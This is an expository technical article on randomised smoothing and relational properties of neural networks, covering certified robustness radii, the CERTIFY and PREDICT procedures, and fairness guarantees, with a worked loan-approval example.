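# Randomised smoothing and relational properties of neural networks: probabilistic guarantees and what they cost to run

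## What is a relational property of a neural network?

Randomised smoothing is a technique for obtaining mathematical guarantees about a neural network's answers. It replaces the network's single answer with a majority vote over its answers to many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. A theorem limits how fast that vote can change as the input changes. The usual guarantee concerns one input, such as a guarantee that no small change to a particular picture will alter its label. Many requirements that people place on neural networks are relational properties, which concern several answers at once. For example, two similar loan applicants should get the same decision, and a compressed network should agree with the original.

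### One input at a time

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a form, and returns a score for each possible class. In most networks, a last step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). The class with the largest number is the network's answer, written class(f(x)), and that number is its confidence, written conf(f(x)). This confidence is an output of the network, and it differs from statistical confidence in an estimate made from samples, which randomised smoothing also needs.

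A perturbation is a change δ added to the input, so that the network receives x + δ in place of x. Its size depends on the ruler. The ℓ2 distance between x and x′ is the ordinary straight-line distance,

‖x − x′‖₂ = √((x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²),

while the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any one coordinate. The two can differ a great deal. If every one of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image shifts by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

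Most verification research has gone into local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)),

where the arrow means "implies". The formula mentions f twice, but x is one particular input. A single run settles class(f(x)) in advance, and from then on the question is whether any x′ in the ball around x produces a different answer from that fixed one. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, point out the limitation: a proof of local robustness at x carries no guarantee for any other input, so it cannot settle whether the network as a whole is robust.

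### Two acceptable answers that are unacceptable together

For example, a loan model might use two features, income x₁ in thousands of pounds and demographic group membership x₂, which is 0 or 1. Its score is s = x₁ + 4x₂ − 50, and it approves the loan when s is at least 0. Its confidence in approval is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the softmax output for approval when approval and rejection have scores s and 0.

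Ann and Ben both earn 48, but Ann belongs to group 1 and Ben to group 0. Ann's score is 2, and the model approves her with confidence 0.88. Ben's score is −2, and the model refuses him with confidence 0.88. Neither decision is odd by itself, since a cautious lender might refuse anyone on that income and a generous one might approve. Both decisions are also locally robust, because moving either person's income up or down by 1 does not change the decision. The fault appears only when the two decisions are compared, because people with the same income but different groups get different decisions.

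Testing a model's answers one at a time cannot replace comparing them. A model that approves everybody treats the groups alike, and so does a model that refuses everybody. To pass every fair model, a test of single answers must therefore accept both "approve" and "refuse" for every applicant, which means it passes every model, including the one that gives Ann and Ben different answers.

A relational property is therefore a condition on several executions taken together. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, give the general form for k runs of one network:

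for all x₁, …, x_k: Φ(x₁, …, x_k) ⇒ Ψ(f(x₁), …, f(x_k)).

Φ is a condition relating the inputs, and Ψ is the condition that their outputs must then satisfy. In the loan example, Φ is "equal incomes, different groups" and Ψ is "same decision". Computer scientists who study ordinary programs call relational properties hyperproperties, and they call those that relate two executions 2-safety properties. A counterexample consists of at least two inputs.

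### Five relational properties

Global robustness looks like an easy extension of local robustness: let x vary as well as x′, so that any two inputs within ε of each other must share a class. Stated so baldly it is useless. Start from an input in one class and walk to an input in another in steps shorter than ε. Somewhere on the way a step crosses from one class to the other, and that step is a violation. If the input space has no gaps, only a network that gives every input the same class can pass. Athavale and colleagues repair the definition by exempting pairs on which the network is unsure:

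for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

In words, if the network's confidence at an input exceeds the threshold κ, every neighbour of that input gets the same class. The version in Athavale and colleagues' paper sets a separate tolerance for each feature. For income changes of at most 1 within a group, the loan model satisfies the condition at κ = 0.75, because two applicants that close in income but on opposite sides of the cut-off both have scores within 1 of zero, where confidence is at most 0.73. The threshold also weakens the property, since a network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies it vacuously and a very high κ excludes most inputs. An alternative, which Athavale and colleagues credit to earlier work, adds a "no answer" class for inputs near a boundary. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang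 and colleagues, 2026) avoids classes and requires a numerical output to change by at most δ when the input changes by at most ε, which suits a controller such as adaptive cruise control.

Individual fairness has the same shape, with a distance between people in place of a distance between pixels. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider a classifier M that assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and require

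for all x, y: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d measures how different two people are for the task, and D measures how different their distributions are. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If M always gives a definite answer, D is either 0 or 1, so d must put any two people with different answers at the maximum distance, which brings back the problem at the boundary. Suppose instead that the loan model approved at random, with its softmax value as the probability. Ann would have a 0.88 chance and Ben 0.12, so D = 0.76. The treatment would be fair only if d put them at least 0.76 apart, but a metric that ignores group membership puts them at 0.

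What counts as fair then depends on d. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose d or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They want it to be public, and they count obtaining it among the hardest parts of their framework. Later work on verification often uses a cruder condition that needs less justification. *Fairify* (2022) requires that two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as race, get the same prediction. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) calls a model unfair if it puts any two similar individuals in different classes. Both are worst-case conditions, as *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) stresses, whereas group fairness compares averages between groups. A lender can have equal approval rates across groups and still treat many pairs like Ann and Ben differently.

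Monotonicity fixes a direction. For a chosen feature i,

for all x, x′ that agree except that x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ: f(x) ≤ f(x′),

with f standing for a numerical output such as a price or a risk score. A bigger house should not have a lower predicted price, other things equal. According to Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, regulation imposes constraints of this sort in credit scoring and insurance pricing. The loan model is monotone in income, since more income always raises s, and it violates fairness all the same. Passing one relational property is no evidence about another.

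A universal perturbation is one change that an attacker adds to many inputs at once. Fix k inputs x₁, …, x_k with correct classes y₁, …, y_k. The network withstands universal perturbations of size ε, up to m errors, if

for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: class(f(xᵢ + δ)) ≠ yᵢ for at most m of the k inputs.

Here the inputs are fixed, and the executions are related because the same δ is added to each input. Suppose two loan applicants in group 0 have incomes of 51 and 49, and the model correctly approves the first and refuses the second. Lowering income by 2 flips the first decision and raising it by 2 flips the second, so analysing each applicant alone shows that both are open to attack and gives no guarantee. But no single change flips both decisions, so the correct bound is at most one error in two. Banerjee and Singh use this situation, a pair of inputs with separate attacks but no common one, to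 show why a verifier that handles executions separately can never prove that bound.

The last property relates two networks on one input. Engineers shrink networks to save energy and computation, and, as *NeuroDiff* (2020) notes, they expect the compressed network to be functionally equivalent to the original. For an old version f, a new version h and a set of inputs I, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) sets out two meanings of agreement:

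for all x in I: ‖f(x) − h(x)‖ < ε (ε-equivalence);

for all x in I: class(f(x)) = class(h(x)) (Top-1 equivalence).

Neither implies the other. If rounding moves the loan model's cut-off from 50 to 50.5, every score shifts by only 0.5, yet applicants in between go from approved to refused. If the new version doubles every score, all decisions stay the same, but the scores can differ by any amount. The choice of I matters as much. Albarghouthi notes that agreement on every possible input is very unlikely in practice and that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, so he only requires agreement on inputs close to a finite set of real images.

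### Running copies side by side

Most verification tools check properties of one network and one input. Self-composition puts a relational property in that form by treating two copies of the network as one larger network that maps the pair (x, x′) to the pair (f(x), f(x′)). "Ann and Ben get the same decision" then describes one output of one network, so an existing tool can in principle check it. Athavale and colleagues build their verifier this way, with a second set of variables and constraints for the second copy. Checking a universal perturbation over k inputs takes k copies, and checking agreement between two versions of a network, f and h, means combining them and giving both the same x.

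Relational properties are hard to verify exactly because the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Modern networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an incoming value z. Each ReLU is either on or off, and is linear in each state. An exact method has to account for both states of every ReLU that could be in either. A network with 50 ReLUs has up to 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, about 10¹⁵, and two copies have up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. These are upper limits, since good solvers rule out most patterns without checking them individually. But Banerjee and Singh calculate that an exact encoding of k runs of a network with n_r ReLUs needs, in the worst case, on the order of n_r × k integer variables, and the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with that number.

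In terms of computational complexity, relational questions are no harder than ordinary ones. Wurm proves that checking monotonicity for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, as is an ordinary check that outputs stay within given limits, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves the same for Top-1 equivalence. For a co-NP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can always establish quickly that none exists. These results describe how computation time grows with the size of the problem, so a relational check can still take much longer when self-composition doubles that size.

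Analysing each copy separately takes less effort but loses the relation between the inputs, which is the reason for a relational analysis. More careful methods track the differences between matching neurons in the two copies. Fukuda and colleagues call these differences relational neurons. If x and x′ differ by at most ε, the differences in the first layer are also small, and a bound on them can be used to bound the differences in each later layer. These bounds are conservative, so these methods may wrongly flag a pair of inputs that satisfies the property.

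### Proving a property or altering the network

A deterministic verifier works from the network's weights and involves no sampling error. It returns a proof, a counterexample or, if its approximations are too coarse or time runs out, no verdict, but it does not change the network. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) notes that verifying fairness gives a formal guarantee where the property holds but does not make the model any fairer. A verifier applied to the loan model would return Ann and Ben as a counterexample, and the lender would still have an unfair model.

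The alternative is to change the network so that the property holds. Deleting the term 4x₂ from the loan model ensures that its output does not depend on group membership, without a search over pairs. But it also changes the model's decisions, and the new model refuses Ann. The same trade-off appears in larger systems. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes constraining weights to be non-negative as a simple way to guarantee monotonicity. It also describes a mixed strategy of training with a growing penalty on violations until the network passes a verifier. Khedr and Shoukry add a fairness penalty during training and then compute provable bounds on the trained network's fairness.

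Randomised smoothing builds a new function g, the smoothed classifier, from the original network f, the base network, without changing f's weights. To classify an input, g repeatedly runs f on the input with fresh Gaussian noise added and returns the class that comes up most often. Every guarantee applies to g, while f may be as fragile as before. The noise makes the vote smooth whatever the weights are, so nobody has to reason about on-off patterns, and the size of f matters only because it affects how long each run takes.

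The strength of the guarantee at a given input depends on how probable the winning class is under the noise. No one can calculate that probability exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated by running f many times, which leaves a small chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Banerjee and Singh set aside relational verifiers based on smoothing because the guarantees are only probabilistic and apply to smoothed models, which need a lot of compute for inference.

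## How does randomised smoothing produce a guarantee?

A smoothing certificate combines a theorem with an estimate. The theorem converts the probability of the base network's most common answer under noise into a radius, and it holds without exception. The certificate is probabilistic only because that probability has to be estimated.

### The smoothed classifier

Let ε be a vector of independent Gaussian noise values, one per input coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The class probability of c at x is P(f(x + ε) = c), the share of noisy copies of x to which f gives class c. In this notation, the smoothed classifier is

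g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c).

The function g is deterministic, although its definition involves noise. The class probabilities at x are fixed numbers, even if they are hard to compute, so g(x) is a definite class unless two classes tie for the highest probability.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. The base network f divides the input space into regions, one or more per class, and g(x) is the class whose regions hold most of the cloud. When x moves to x + δ, the cloud moves with it but the regions stay fixed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the clouds around two nearby inputs overlap heavily, which limits how far any class probability can change, whatever the shape of the regions. The cloud is much wider than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a 784-pixel image has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5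 × √784 = 14, while the certified radii in the examples below are mostly around 1.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, turned this idea into a guarantee using differential privacy, which limits how much a randomised computation can reveal about any one record in its data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a stronger guarantee using Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone.

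### The theorem

The formula uses the function Φ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.977. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. As the probability approaches 1, Φ⁻¹ grows without limit.

Let c_A be the most likely class at x, with probability p_A, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up. Then

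g(x + δ) = c_A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53. Replacing p_A with a smaller number and p_B with a larger one shrinks R, so the theorem stays true and can be used without knowing the exact probabilities.

The base network can be any function, deterministic or random, and the formula depends on x only through the class probabilities. The guarantee is therefore only that g's answer stays the same throughout the ball, and that answer may be wrong.

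Raising σ increases R only if the class probabilities stay high enough, and they usually fall because heavier noise hides more of the input. A network trained without noise tends to perform poorly on noisy inputs. The theorem still holds for such a network, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that useful certificates typically require a base network trained on noisy data, as Cohen and colleagues' network is.

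The formula of Cohen and colleagues guarantees robustness within a larger radius than the earlier formulas do for the same smoothed classifier. With p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, it gives a radius of 1.16, compared with 0.95 from the formula of Li and colleagues and 0.28 from that of Lecuyer and colleagues.

### Why the worst base network is a half-space

The proof is simplest with two classes, c_A and c_B. Then p_B = 1 − p_A, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

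For a given perturbation δ, the smoothed classifier returns c_A at x + δ if f returns c_A on more than half of the cloud centred there. All we know about f is that it returns c_A on a share p_A of the cloud centred on x. We therefore consider the worst case, which is the base network that has the same share at x but returns c_A on the smallest possible share of the cloud at x + δ. If even that share is more than half, then f also returns c_A on more than half of the cloud at x + δ.

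Finding the worst network is a budgeting problem. Someone designing it must assign c_A to a set of points that has probability p_A around x, and wants that set to have as little probability as possible around x + δ. What matters at each point z is the ratio of the two densities:

(density around x + δ) / (density around x) = exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²).

The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. In one dimension, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, it is 0.08 one unit behind x, 0.61 at x and 4.5 one unit ahead. Points far behind x use up the budget while adding little around x + δ, so the designer should assign c_A to those first and work forward until the budget runs out. The resulting f returns c_A on a half-space behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and c_B everywhere beyond it.

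No other arrangement is worse, because any other set with the same probability around x must replace some points behind the boundary with points beyond it. Every point added has a higher ratio than every point removed, so the set's probability around x + δ can only rise. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933 to identify the most powerful statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

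The rest is arithmetic along one line. For the half-space to hold a share p_A of the cloud around x, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. Moving the centre a distance ‖δ‖₂ towards the boundary reduces the share of c_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the boundary lies 1.16 ahead of x. A perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the worst-case share from 0.99 to 0.91, one of length 1 lowers it to 0.63, and at 1.16 it reaches one half.

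With more than two classes, the same argument applies to c_A and to each rival class. The share of c_A falls no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), and the rival's share rises no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The general formula has a factor of one half because both shares can move towards each other. The same inequalities hold between any two inputs, so they also limit how quickly a class probability can change anywhere in the input space.

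The certified region is a ball because Gaussian noise is equally spread in all directions. The formula for its radius does not include the number of coordinates, but Cohen and colleagues argue that the radius can still grow with image size because larger images tolerate more noise. If an image has twice as many pixels along each side, f can average each 2 × 2 block before classifying, which halves the noise. Noise at 2σ on the large image then produces the same votes as noise at σ on the small one, so the radius doubles. A change that looks the same on both images also has twice the ℓ2 length on the large one, so the doubled radius covers the same visible changes.

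### How tight the radius is

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any δ longer than R, the worst-case construction gives a base network that has exactly those probabilities at x but whose smoothed classifier does not return c_A at x + δ. A larger radius therefore requires further information about f.

Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier with two classes does not change any of its decisions, and that R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The loan model is linear, with score x₁ + 4x₂ − 50. Ann's score of 2 puts her 2/√(1² + 4²) = 0.49 from the boundary, and R equals that distance for any σ. Ben, with a score of −2, has the same radius on the other side. The smoothed model still approves Ann and refuses Ben, so smoothing alone does not make an unfair model fair.

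For other networks, the certified radius is far smaller than the true one. Suppose the input is a single number, σ = 1, and f returns class 2 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, class 1 has probability 0.54, which gives a radius of only 0.1. But moving x away from 0 only makes class 2 less likely, so g returns class 1 for every input. Cohen and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero while the true radius is infinite, so a small certified radius is weak evidence that g is fragile.

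### CERTIFY: from votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues call their procedure for estimating p_A and issuing a certificate CERTIFY:

1. Run f on N₀ noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on N fresh noisy copies and count the votes K for the candidate.
3. From K and N, compute a number p_low that has at most a chance α of exceeding the candidate's true class probability.
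4. If p_low is greater than one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

Cohen and colleagues set N₀ = 100, N = 100,000 and α = 0.001 in most of their experiments. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, a small pilot sample followed by a much larger one is still typical.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because choosing a winner and measuring its support from the same votes would exaggerate that support. For example, if f chose at random among ten classes, the most common class in 100 runs would typically have about 15 votes, although its true probability is 0.1. A wrong candidate from step 1 does not make a false certificate more likely. If the candidate is not g(x), its probability is at most one half, so p_low can exceed one half only if step 3 fails. The size of N₀ therefore affects how often CERTIFY abstains, but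 not the failure probability.

Step 4 treats all the other classes as a single rival with probability at most 1 − p_low. Cohen and colleagues justify this by saying that the votes not going to c_A usually go to one runner-up. When the noise is heavy, the simplification can make the certified radius noticeably smaller. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) compared it with bounding p_A and p_B separately and dividing α between the two bounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with σ = 1, separate bounds raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. Separate bounds can also certify an input where p_A is below one half, which CERTIFY cannot do.

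### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Step 3 uses a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For every value p that the candidate's true probability might have, the method calculates the chance of getting K or more votes out of N, and discards p if that chance is α or less. The lower bound p_low is the smallest value that remains. The method discards the true value only when K is so high that the chance of getting K or more votes was at most α, so the failure probability is at most α.

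Software can compute p_low without searching through all these values. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper that applies smoothing to image fingerprints, gives p_low as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1. If all N votes go to the candidate, p_low is the value of p for which p^N = α, so p_low = α^(1/N). This limits the certified radius for any given N, even when f returns the same class for every input and the true radius is infinite.

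The bound is conservative because a count can take only N + 1 values, which keeps the chance of failure below α for most true probabilities. With two runs and α = 0.05, for example, the possible lower bounds are 0, 0.025 and 0.224, so the method can never overestimate a true probability above 0.224. Voráček adds a random draw that interpolates between neighbouring bounds, which makes the chance of failure exactly α, and he proves that no valid bound is less conservative. The improvement is largest when nearly all the votes agree.

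### A worked certificate

For example, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image might get the label "cat". The observed share is then 0.99, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.98899. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98899) = 2.29, the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or 1.14 when rounded down. If 0.99 were the exact probability, the radius would be 1.16, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by only about 0.02.

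Other counts with the same settings give the following results.

| Votes for the candidate, out of 100,000 | Lower bound on its probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | radius 1.90 |
| 99,000 | 0.98899 | radius 1.14 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | radius 0.12 |
| 50,200 | 0.497 | abstain |

The candidate in the last row has a majority of the votes, but a true probability below one half could easily have produced the same count.

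If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.14 covers any change to a single pixel. On an image of 784 pixels, it also covers a shift of 0.04 in every pixel, which has an ℓ2 length of 0.04 × √784 = 1.12, but not a shift of 0.1 in every pixel, which has a length of 2.8.

### What the failure probability means

For any input, the probability that CERTIFY returns a false certificate is at most α, taken over the random noise it draws and not over possible inputs or attacks. If p_low is a valid lower bound, the theorem covers every perturbation inside the radius, including one chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of f. If p_low is too high, the radius is larger than the theorem supports, although g may still be constant within it because the real f is rarely the worst case.

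The failure probability α limits how often CERTIFY gives a false certificate to an input around which g is not robust. Suppose α = 0.001 and someone runs CERTIFY on 10,000 inputs, and g is not robust at radius 1 around any of them. Up to 10 of the inputs could be expected to get a certificate of radius 1 or more, and all of those certificates would be false. So α = 0.001 does not mean that each certificate has a 99.9% chance of being true. Voráček points out that confidence intervals give no such guarantee for an individual estimate after the sampling is done. The share of certificates that are false also depends on how many of the inputs g is robust around.

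False certificates can also inflate the reported percentage of test images that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues give a formula to correct for this. With 500 images and α = 0.001, a measured 49% becomes a lower bound of 48%, which holds with 99.9% confidence. They consider the difference negligible.

Running CERTIFY again after a disappointing result also weakens the guarantee. Each attempt has its own chance of failure, so the best of ten results at α = 0.001 has a failure probability of up to 0.01. Voráček describes α as a budget, which a single test at level α uses up.

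### PREDICT: an answer without a radius

Often a user wants only the smoothed classifier's answer. Cohen and colleagues provide a procedure for this, PREDICT, which takes less computation because it only has to establish which class is ahead, not the exact size of its share. It runs f on N noisy copies of x and takes the two highest class counts, n_A and n_B. It then tests whether a fair coin tossed n_A + n_B times could plausibly have given a split this uneven. If the two-sided p-value (the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction) is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains.

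Unlike CERTIFY, PREDICT uses the same votes to pick the winner and to test it. Hung and Fithian (2016) prove in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* that this is valid. In one of their examples, a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, Donald Trump had 276 votes and Ted Cruz had 214. If each of those 490 voters had been equally likely to choose either candidate, a gap at least this large would have had probability 0.006. Trump can therefore be declared the leader at the 0.05 level, with no further correction for having picked the top two from a long list. If a network's votes divided in the same way, PREDICT would abstain at α = 0.001.

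The proof relies on a two-sided test. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes the p-value in PREDICT as the chance of at least n_A successes, which is one-sided and half as large as the two-sided p-value. Implementing that description with the same threshold would give fewer abstentions, but with many classes Hung and Fithian's theorem would then bound the failure probability by about 2α rather than α.

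In PREDICT, α is the maximum chance of returning a class other than g(x). It doesn't limit the chance that g(x) differs from the true label, so PREDICT can reproduce the smoothed classifier's mistakes with high confidence. It also doesn't limit how often the procedure abstains.

A certificate of radius R around x guarantees that g gives the same answer at x + δ whenever δ is shorter than R, but it does not guarantee that PREDICT can establish that answer. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can choose a δ just inside the radius where c_A gets barely more than half of the votes, so that PREDICT usually abstains. The chance that it returns a different class is still at most α. Where abstaining would itself be harmful, they suggest certifying a smaller radius within which c_A keeps a set margin over every other class.

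## How does smoothing constrain every pair of inputs at once?

A certified radius applies to only one input, because it depends on the class probabilities at that input. But the inequality used to derive it holds between any two inputs. This inequality can be rewritten as a limit on how fast the class probabilities can change as the input changes, and that limit applies to the whole smoothed classifier.

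### The Lipschitz form

A function is Lipschitz if the difference between its outputs at any two inputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those inputs. That multiple is its Lipschitz constant. Write p_c(x) for the class probability of c at x. For every base network, every class c and every pair of inputs x and x′,

|Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) − Φ⁻¹(p_c(x′))| ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂/σ.

So Φ⁻¹ of a class probability is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. Salman, Yang and colleagues proved this for σ = 1 in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), and Levine, Singla and Feizi independently proved it for any σ in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019).

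A vote share can change more between two inputs when it is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. For example, if σ = 0.5 and the inputs are 0.5 apart, Φ⁻¹ of the share can differ by at most 1. A share of 0.99 at one input can then fall only to about 0.91 at the other, but a share of 0.5 can become anything between about 0.16 and 0.84.

Levine and colleagues start from the half-space argument of Cohen and colleagues, in which a perturbation δ lowers a share p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) in the worst case. Applying Φ⁻¹ to that expression gives Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ. Salman and colleagues bound the slope instead. Among all base networks with a share p at x, a half-space gives the share its steepest slope, which is the height of the standard bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is the reciprocal of that height, so the heights cancel and Φ⁻¹ of the share has a slope of at most 1/σ.

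The bell curve peaks at 1/√(2π) = 0.40, so a class probability itself changes by at most 0.40/σ per unit of distance. This bound is simpler than the Lipschitz form, and a fairness theorem below uses it, but it is weaker when one class gets nearly all the votes. With σ = 0.5, it guarantees that a share of 0.99 stays above one half for a distance of 0.61. The Lipschitz form guarantees this for a distance of 1.16, the same radius as the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

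Both proofs cover any function with values between 0 and 1, so the bound also applies to a softmax score averaged over noisy copies of an input. Levine and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on a network's answer. If the averaged scores of two pixels are far enough apart, no small perturbation can reverse their order.

### A vote share that guarantees the neighbours

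Suppose class c has a probability above Φ(ε/σ) at x. Then Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) is greater than ε/σ. Moving to an input x′ within distance ε lowers it by at most ε/σ, so Φ⁻¹(p_c(x′)) is still positive and c still has more than half of the votes at x′. Therefore

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε and p_c(x) > Φ(ε/σ) ⇒ g(x) = g(x′) = c.

This is the confidence-based form of global robustness that Athavale and colleagues proposed, with κ = Φ(ε/σ) and the smoothed classifier g in place of f. The threshold κ depends only on the ratio of ε to σ. It is 0.69 if ε is half of σ, 0.841 if they are equal (as with ε = σ = 0.5), and 0.977 if ε is twice σ. The threshold cannot be lower for arbitrary base networks, because a half-space network whose class has a share below Φ(ε/σ) at x has a neighbour within ε where that class loses the majority.

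Here, confidence means the smoothed vote, which is the share of noisy copies of an input that the base network f assigns to a class. This differs from a softmax score. A network can give "cat" a softmax score of 0.99 on a clean photograph and still give other answers on most noisy copies. It can also score "cat" no higher than 0.4 on any noisy copy but rank it first on every one, which makes the vote share 1. Thresholds of 0.841 on the vote and on softmax therefore exempt different inputs, and a single run of f does not show whether an input passes the vote threshold.

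The implication involves no sampling and has no failure probability. It holds for every classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise, even if the base network is untrained. Sampling is needed to check whether a particular input is above the threshold. CERTIFY can do this, because a lower bound p_low above Φ(ε/σ) is equivalent to a certified radius above ε. If the input passes, the smoothed answer is also known for all its neighbours, without sampling at any of them.

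Like the original version, the property is vacuous if no input passes the threshold, which can happen when the noise is very heavy. The only way to find out how many inputs pass is to test real ones.

### Fairness from the choice of noise

Suppose the lender smooths the loan model with σ = 1 in both features, income and group membership. This adds noise with standard deviation √(1² + 4²) = 4.1 to the score, so Ann's chance of approval is Φ(2/4.1) = 0.69 and Ben's is 0.31. Their inputs are 1 apart, and the more likely outcome for each has probability 0.69. This is below the threshold of 0.841 for ε = 1, so global robustness gives no guarantee for this pair. Individual fairness covers every input, so it requires a limit on the difference between 0.69 and 0.31.

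Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, prove such a limit. Their smoothed model h returns the class probabilities themselves and does not pick a winner. They measure the distance between two people with a weight wᵢ for each feature:

d(x, x′) = √(Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

If the noise added to feature i is Gaussian with variance 1/(2πwᵢ), then for every base network with two classes,

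for all x, x′: D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′),

where D is the total variation distance. This is the definition of Dwork and colleagues, and it holds for all pairs at once.

The factor 2π comes from the peak height of the Gaussian noise density, 1/(σ√(2π)). The worst base network is again a half-space. When an input moves a distance s towards the boundary in a single feature, the probability mass that crosses the boundary is at most s times this height. Setting this equal to the permitted difference, s√w, gives σ² = 1/(2πw). A feature with a large weight needs little noise, because a difference in that feature can justify different treatment. The required noise grows as the weight shrinks, and a weight of zero would need infinite noise, which has the same effect as deleting the feature.

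Yeom and Fredrikson state the Gaussian theorem for two classes, for simplicity, but it extends to any number of classes. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of classes. Each set defines a two-class problem, in the set or not in the set, and the theorem applies to each of these problems.

With σ = 1 in both features, the weights in the loan example are 1/(2π) = 0.16, which puts Ann and Ben 0.40 apart. Their chances of approval differ by 0.37, just inside the limit. If a regulator decided that group membership may account for a difference of at most 0.05, the group field would need a weight of 0.0025 and a noise level of 8.0. Ann's chance would become 0.525 and Ben's 0.475, which meets the requirement. But the added noise would also reduce the influence of income. A group-0 applicant on 80, whom the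 original model approves outright, would have only an 83% chance. A base network trained on inputs with this noise should be less affected, because the group field would carry almost no information and the network could rely on income. Yeom and Fredrikson add the smoothing noise to their training data for the sake of accuracy.

They prove a similar theorem for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. It covers a wider family of distances, the weighted ℓp metrics,

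d(x, x′) = (Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1,

and any number of classes. The density of the noise at a point t is proportional to exp(−2d(0, t)). Moving the input by a distance d changes that density by a factor of at most e^(2d) anywhere, so no class probability changes by more than the same factor. A result from differential privacy then limits the total variation distance to (e^(2d) − 1)/(e^(2d) + 1), which is never more than d.

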